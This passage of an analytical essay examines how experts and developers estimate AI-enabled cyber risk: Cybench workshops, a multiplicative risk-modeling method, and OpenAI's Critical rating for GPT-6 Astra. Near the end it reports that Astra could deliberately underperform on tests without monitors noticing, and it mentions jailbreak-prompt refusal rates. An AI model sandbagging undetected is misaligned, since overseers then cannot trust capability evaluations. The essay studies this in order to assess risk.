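| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

The first two rows contain answers from seven people and the other three from five. For the hardest puzzle, the five answers were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%. Murray and colleagues summarise the experts' view of a model that can solve all of Cybench as a 40% to 65% chance of success, but none of those five answers falls in that range. If the rest of the risk equation stayed the same, Group A's average would multiply the expected harm by 2.9 and Group B's by 1.5.

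The groups disagreed about what the puzzles measure, which is a question of construct validity that running Cybench again would not settle. Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve the harder puzzles would help them a lot. Group B replied, in effect, that each puzzle is an isolated problem, whereas a real operation involves many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to get the best out of a model.

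The five answers were also not independent. One member of Group B noted that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard a puzzle was and more about whether it resembled a real network. Group A's first estimates for the second puzzle were higher than Group B's (35% to 55%, compared with 25% to 30%). Neither group had discussed that puzzle yet, but both had discussed the first one.

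Two members of Group A gave lower estimates for the third puzzle than for the second, although the third had taken people about three times as long to solve. A model that can solve a harder puzzle in addition to all the easier ones should be at least as helpful. One of the two explained that the third puzzle was more tedious but needed less creativity, so that member evidently doubted that first-solve time measures difficulty.

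Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and the time for discussion short. They excluded the responses of two experts who had misunderstood the question. Some participants felt that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty had raised their estimates. Others asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. The researchers conclude that more puzzles of this kind would not help, and recommend tests that are closer to the real risk, such as uplift trials.

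### A model of the whole risk

In December 2025, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a fuller method that covers every factor in the risk equation. It starts with a scenario that specifies the kind of attacker, the target and the type of attack. The analysts divide the chance of success into steps that must all succeed, so that

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

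where each p is the chance of completing one step after completing the one before.

The analysts first estimate every number for a world without AI, using crime statistics, case histories and expert advice. To see whether expert review catches errors, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario before sending it to a reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three. That is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, who might have missed subtler errors.

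For each number that AI might change, the analysts then choose an indicator, usually a benchmark with tasks similar to the step that number describes. The benchmark must still be hard for the best models. From each benchmark they take about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and each task defines a capability level. A model at a given level solves that task and all easier ones more than nine times out of ten, and usually fails at harder ones. This definition removes one ambiguity that had troubled the experts in the Cybench workshop.

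For each number and each capability level, every expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss their reasons and make a second round of estimates. This process takes weeks or months.

#### Combining the estimates

The analysts turn each expert's answers into a probability distribution. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, they use one whose mean is

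(a + 4m + b) / 6,

where m is the best guess and a and b are the lowest and highest possible values. If a is 10, m is 20 and b is 90, the mean is 30. It is well above the best guess because the highest value is so far away.

A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each input from that expert's distributions and calculates the resulting harm. Repeating this many times gives a range of results and shows how likely each is. The range reflects the experts' uncertainty about the inputs, but not every error in the model's structure. For example, the method does not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although more people would probably try if attacks succeeded more often.

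#### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from simple fraud to espionage by states. Its indicators were Cybench and BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software flaws. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Those nine worked on one scenario, extortion of small businesses, which required up to 50 sets of estimates from each person in each round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds.

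They also ran the simulated experts on the extortion scenario to compare them with human experts. The simulated probability estimates differed from the human ones by less than 6% on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. When the researchers multiplied all the estimates together, the increase in total risk was much larger with the human estimates than with the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large. The human answers had problems too. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure for a world without AI, and another gave the same value for every capability level.

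According to the results, the AI of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in two. The simulated experts sometimes argued that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the decrease in those two scenarios came from how the experts expressed uncertainty, because the formula for the mean includes the lowest and highest values as well as the best guess. Suppose the estimate without AI has a lowest value of 10, a best guess of 20 and a highest value of 90, which gives a mean of 30. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess of 20 but narrows the range to between 10 and 30, the mean drops to 20 and the calculated risk falls by a third.

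Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They assume every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI and leave out new defences that companies might adopt in response.

### One score and two risk estimates

An invented example shows how much those two assumptions can matter. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 10 attacks a year, and each successful attack does $1 million of damage. Without AI, 5% of attempts succeed, so the groups carry out 50 successful attacks and do $50 million of damage a year. A new model then reaches a certain level on a benchmark. Experts agree that a group with full access to a model at that level would succeed in 10% of its attempts against today's defences.

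| Input | Open access, same defences | Limited access, better defences | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 100 | 100 | Crime data |
| Attempts per group | 10 | 10 | Crime data |
| Chance of success without the model | 5% | 5% | Crime data |
| Chance of success with the model | 10% | 10% | Experts' reading of the score |
| Share of groups with access | 100% | 20% | Assumption |
| Attacks that better defences stop | None | Half of those that would have succeeded | Assumption |
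| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million | Crime data |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$100 million** | **$30 million** | |

With open access and the same defences, 10% of 1,000 attempts succeed, so the expected damage doubles to $100 million. With limited access, 200 attempts have a 10% chance of success and 800 have a 5% chance, so 60 would succeed. If companies use the new model to find and repair their own weaknesses, and this stops half of those 60, the expected damage falls to $30 million, less than before the model existed.

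The benchmark score is the same in both columns, and it informed only one input, the 10%. Even that figure depends on the experts' view of what the benchmark measures. In the full method, experts also estimate how each capability level would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. A score can therefore influence more of the table than it does here, but only through more expert judgements. Improving the benchmark would not show how many groups can get access or how quickly companies will repair their systems.

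### How developers decide that a model has crossed a threshold

Developers' safety policies don't need most of these inputs because they set thresholds for ability instead of expected harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High level and a more serious Critical level. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and develop working ways to exploit them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

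Such a threshold is easier to apply than an estimate of harm because it does not require counting criminals. Murray and colleagues object in both of their December papers that it does not measure risk, so it cannot be used to determine how much a safeguard reduces the risk or whether the reduction is enough. In the invented example, the model has the same ability in both columns, so its position relative to any threshold is also the same.

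#### Why low and high scores support different conclusions

A benchmark task is usually easier than the ability that the threshold describes, so a model that fails the task probably lacks the ability, but a model that passes may still lack it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is above the threshold, and then tests it. The table uses invented pass rates to show how the result should change that estimate.

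| Elicitation | Models above the threshold that pass | Models below it that pass | Chance of being above after a pass | Chance of being above after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95% | 40% | 50% | 3% |
| Weak | 60% | 20% | 56% | 18% |

With strong elicitation, failing the test lowers the chance that the model has the dangerous ability from 30% to 3%, which could justify concluding that the model is below the threshold. Passing raises the chance only to 50%, because many weaker models pass too. The developer then has good reason to say that it cannot rule out the ability, but not that the model has it. If elicitation is weak, perhaps because a poor harness held the model back, the chance after a failed test is still 18%.

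How much certainty the developer needs depends on how bad each mistake would be. If missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as taking unnecessary precautions, precautions make sense whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. In the table, that means taking precautions in every case except a fail after strong elicitation.

#### OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra

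OpenAI took precautions in this way in August 2026, while GPT-6 Astra was still in development. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says that after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The company continued testing but paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

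On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. But OpenAI was concerned that benchmark material had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In separate expert-led tests, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and produced working attacks on both.

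The expert-led tests support the Critical rating better than the perfect score does, because they came close to demonstrating the ability the threshold describes. The rating still requires some extrapolation, since the threshold refers to many systems and OpenAI's announcement describes expert-led tests on two. But after those results, it would have been hard to argue that Astra was below the threshold.

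OpenAI ran the new test with the permissions it gives approved security specialists, so the results overstate what an ordinary user could do with Astra. The announcement also reports that, on prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for harmful help with cyberattacks, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%. It would be wrong to use the remaining 8.5% in a risk model as the share of criminals with access. The true share could be higher, because criminals can try more than once, or lower, because OpenAI has further safeguards, such as monitoring accounts for misuse.

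OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and at first limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers. The company had concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. None of its three statements from August and September includes an estimate of the expected harm, so outsiders cannot tell which assumptions about attackers and defences the decision depends on. OpenAI still rates Astra as Critical in the model's system card, a safety report it revised on 22 and 29 September (OpenAI, 2026).

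OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, also reports that Astra could do badly on tests on purpose, when instructed to, without the company's monitors noticing. This does not show that Astra hides its abilities when nobody asks it to, and deliberate failure could not explain its high scores. But if a later model scored low, strong elicitation might not be enough to conclude that it was below a threshold, and the developer would also need evidence that the model had not done badly on purpose.

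### Whether numerical estimates give false precision

Some researchers want developers and regulators to go beyond thresholds and estimate risk in numbers. The main objection is that such numbers look like measurements but are a few people's opinions multiplied together. Multiplying can also compound small errors. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a true 50% chance of success, and experts put each at 60%. They would estimate the attack's chance of success at 7.8%, about two and a half times the true figure of 3.1%. Reporting a range does not solve this if all the experts make the same mistake.

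Defenders of numerical estimates reply that verbal ratings contain the same errors but hide them. Calling a risk "moderate" also requires assumptions about access, defences and damage. If the experts in the Cybench workshop had said only that a strong model would help criminals "significantly", both groups might have agreed, and nobody would have noticed that one meant 38% and the other 72%. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues add that people can learn from numerical estimates that prove wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly figures do not change, the model needs revising.

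That argument is weaker in practice. Murray and colleagues accept that models' abilities and the number of attacks change at the same time, which makes it hard to attribute a change in attacks to a particular level of ability. If the predicted damage did not occur, the experts might have overestimated the model, or safeguards and defences might have worked.

Supporters also point to aviation and nuclear power, where regulators have used numerical estimates for decades. The US aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. But engineers can test a part thousands of times and, unlike a criminal, a part does not change its behaviour to defeat the safety system. The nuclear industry is a closer precedent because it uses expert judgement where data are scarce, though reactors do not adapt to defeat safety measures either.

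A compromise is to rate likelihood and harm in broad bands. The methodology paper describes a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues for bands that span whole orders of magnitude. This avoids false precision but can hide differences that matter. In the invented example, a band from $10 million to $100 million would contain both results, although one is twice the damage without AI and the other is well below it.

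Comparisons between estimates are usually more reliable than the totals themselves. If each successful attack in the example cost $3 million, both estimates would be too low by a factor of three, but limited access and better defences would still reduce the damage by 70%. Murray and colleagues, in their report on the nine scenarios, likewise think the results could help set priorities even though the exact figures are unreliable. That seems reasonable when an error affects both sides of a comparison equally, but it fails when the error affects only one side, as when the simulated experts gave narrower ranges for a world with AI than the analysts had given for a world without it.

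The best test would be to publish predictions before an uplift trial and then compare them with the results. Murray and colleagues hope to do this for cybersecurity. Such a trial could show whether Group A or Group B was closer to the truth about the model tested, but not how many criminals would use that model or how much damage they would do.
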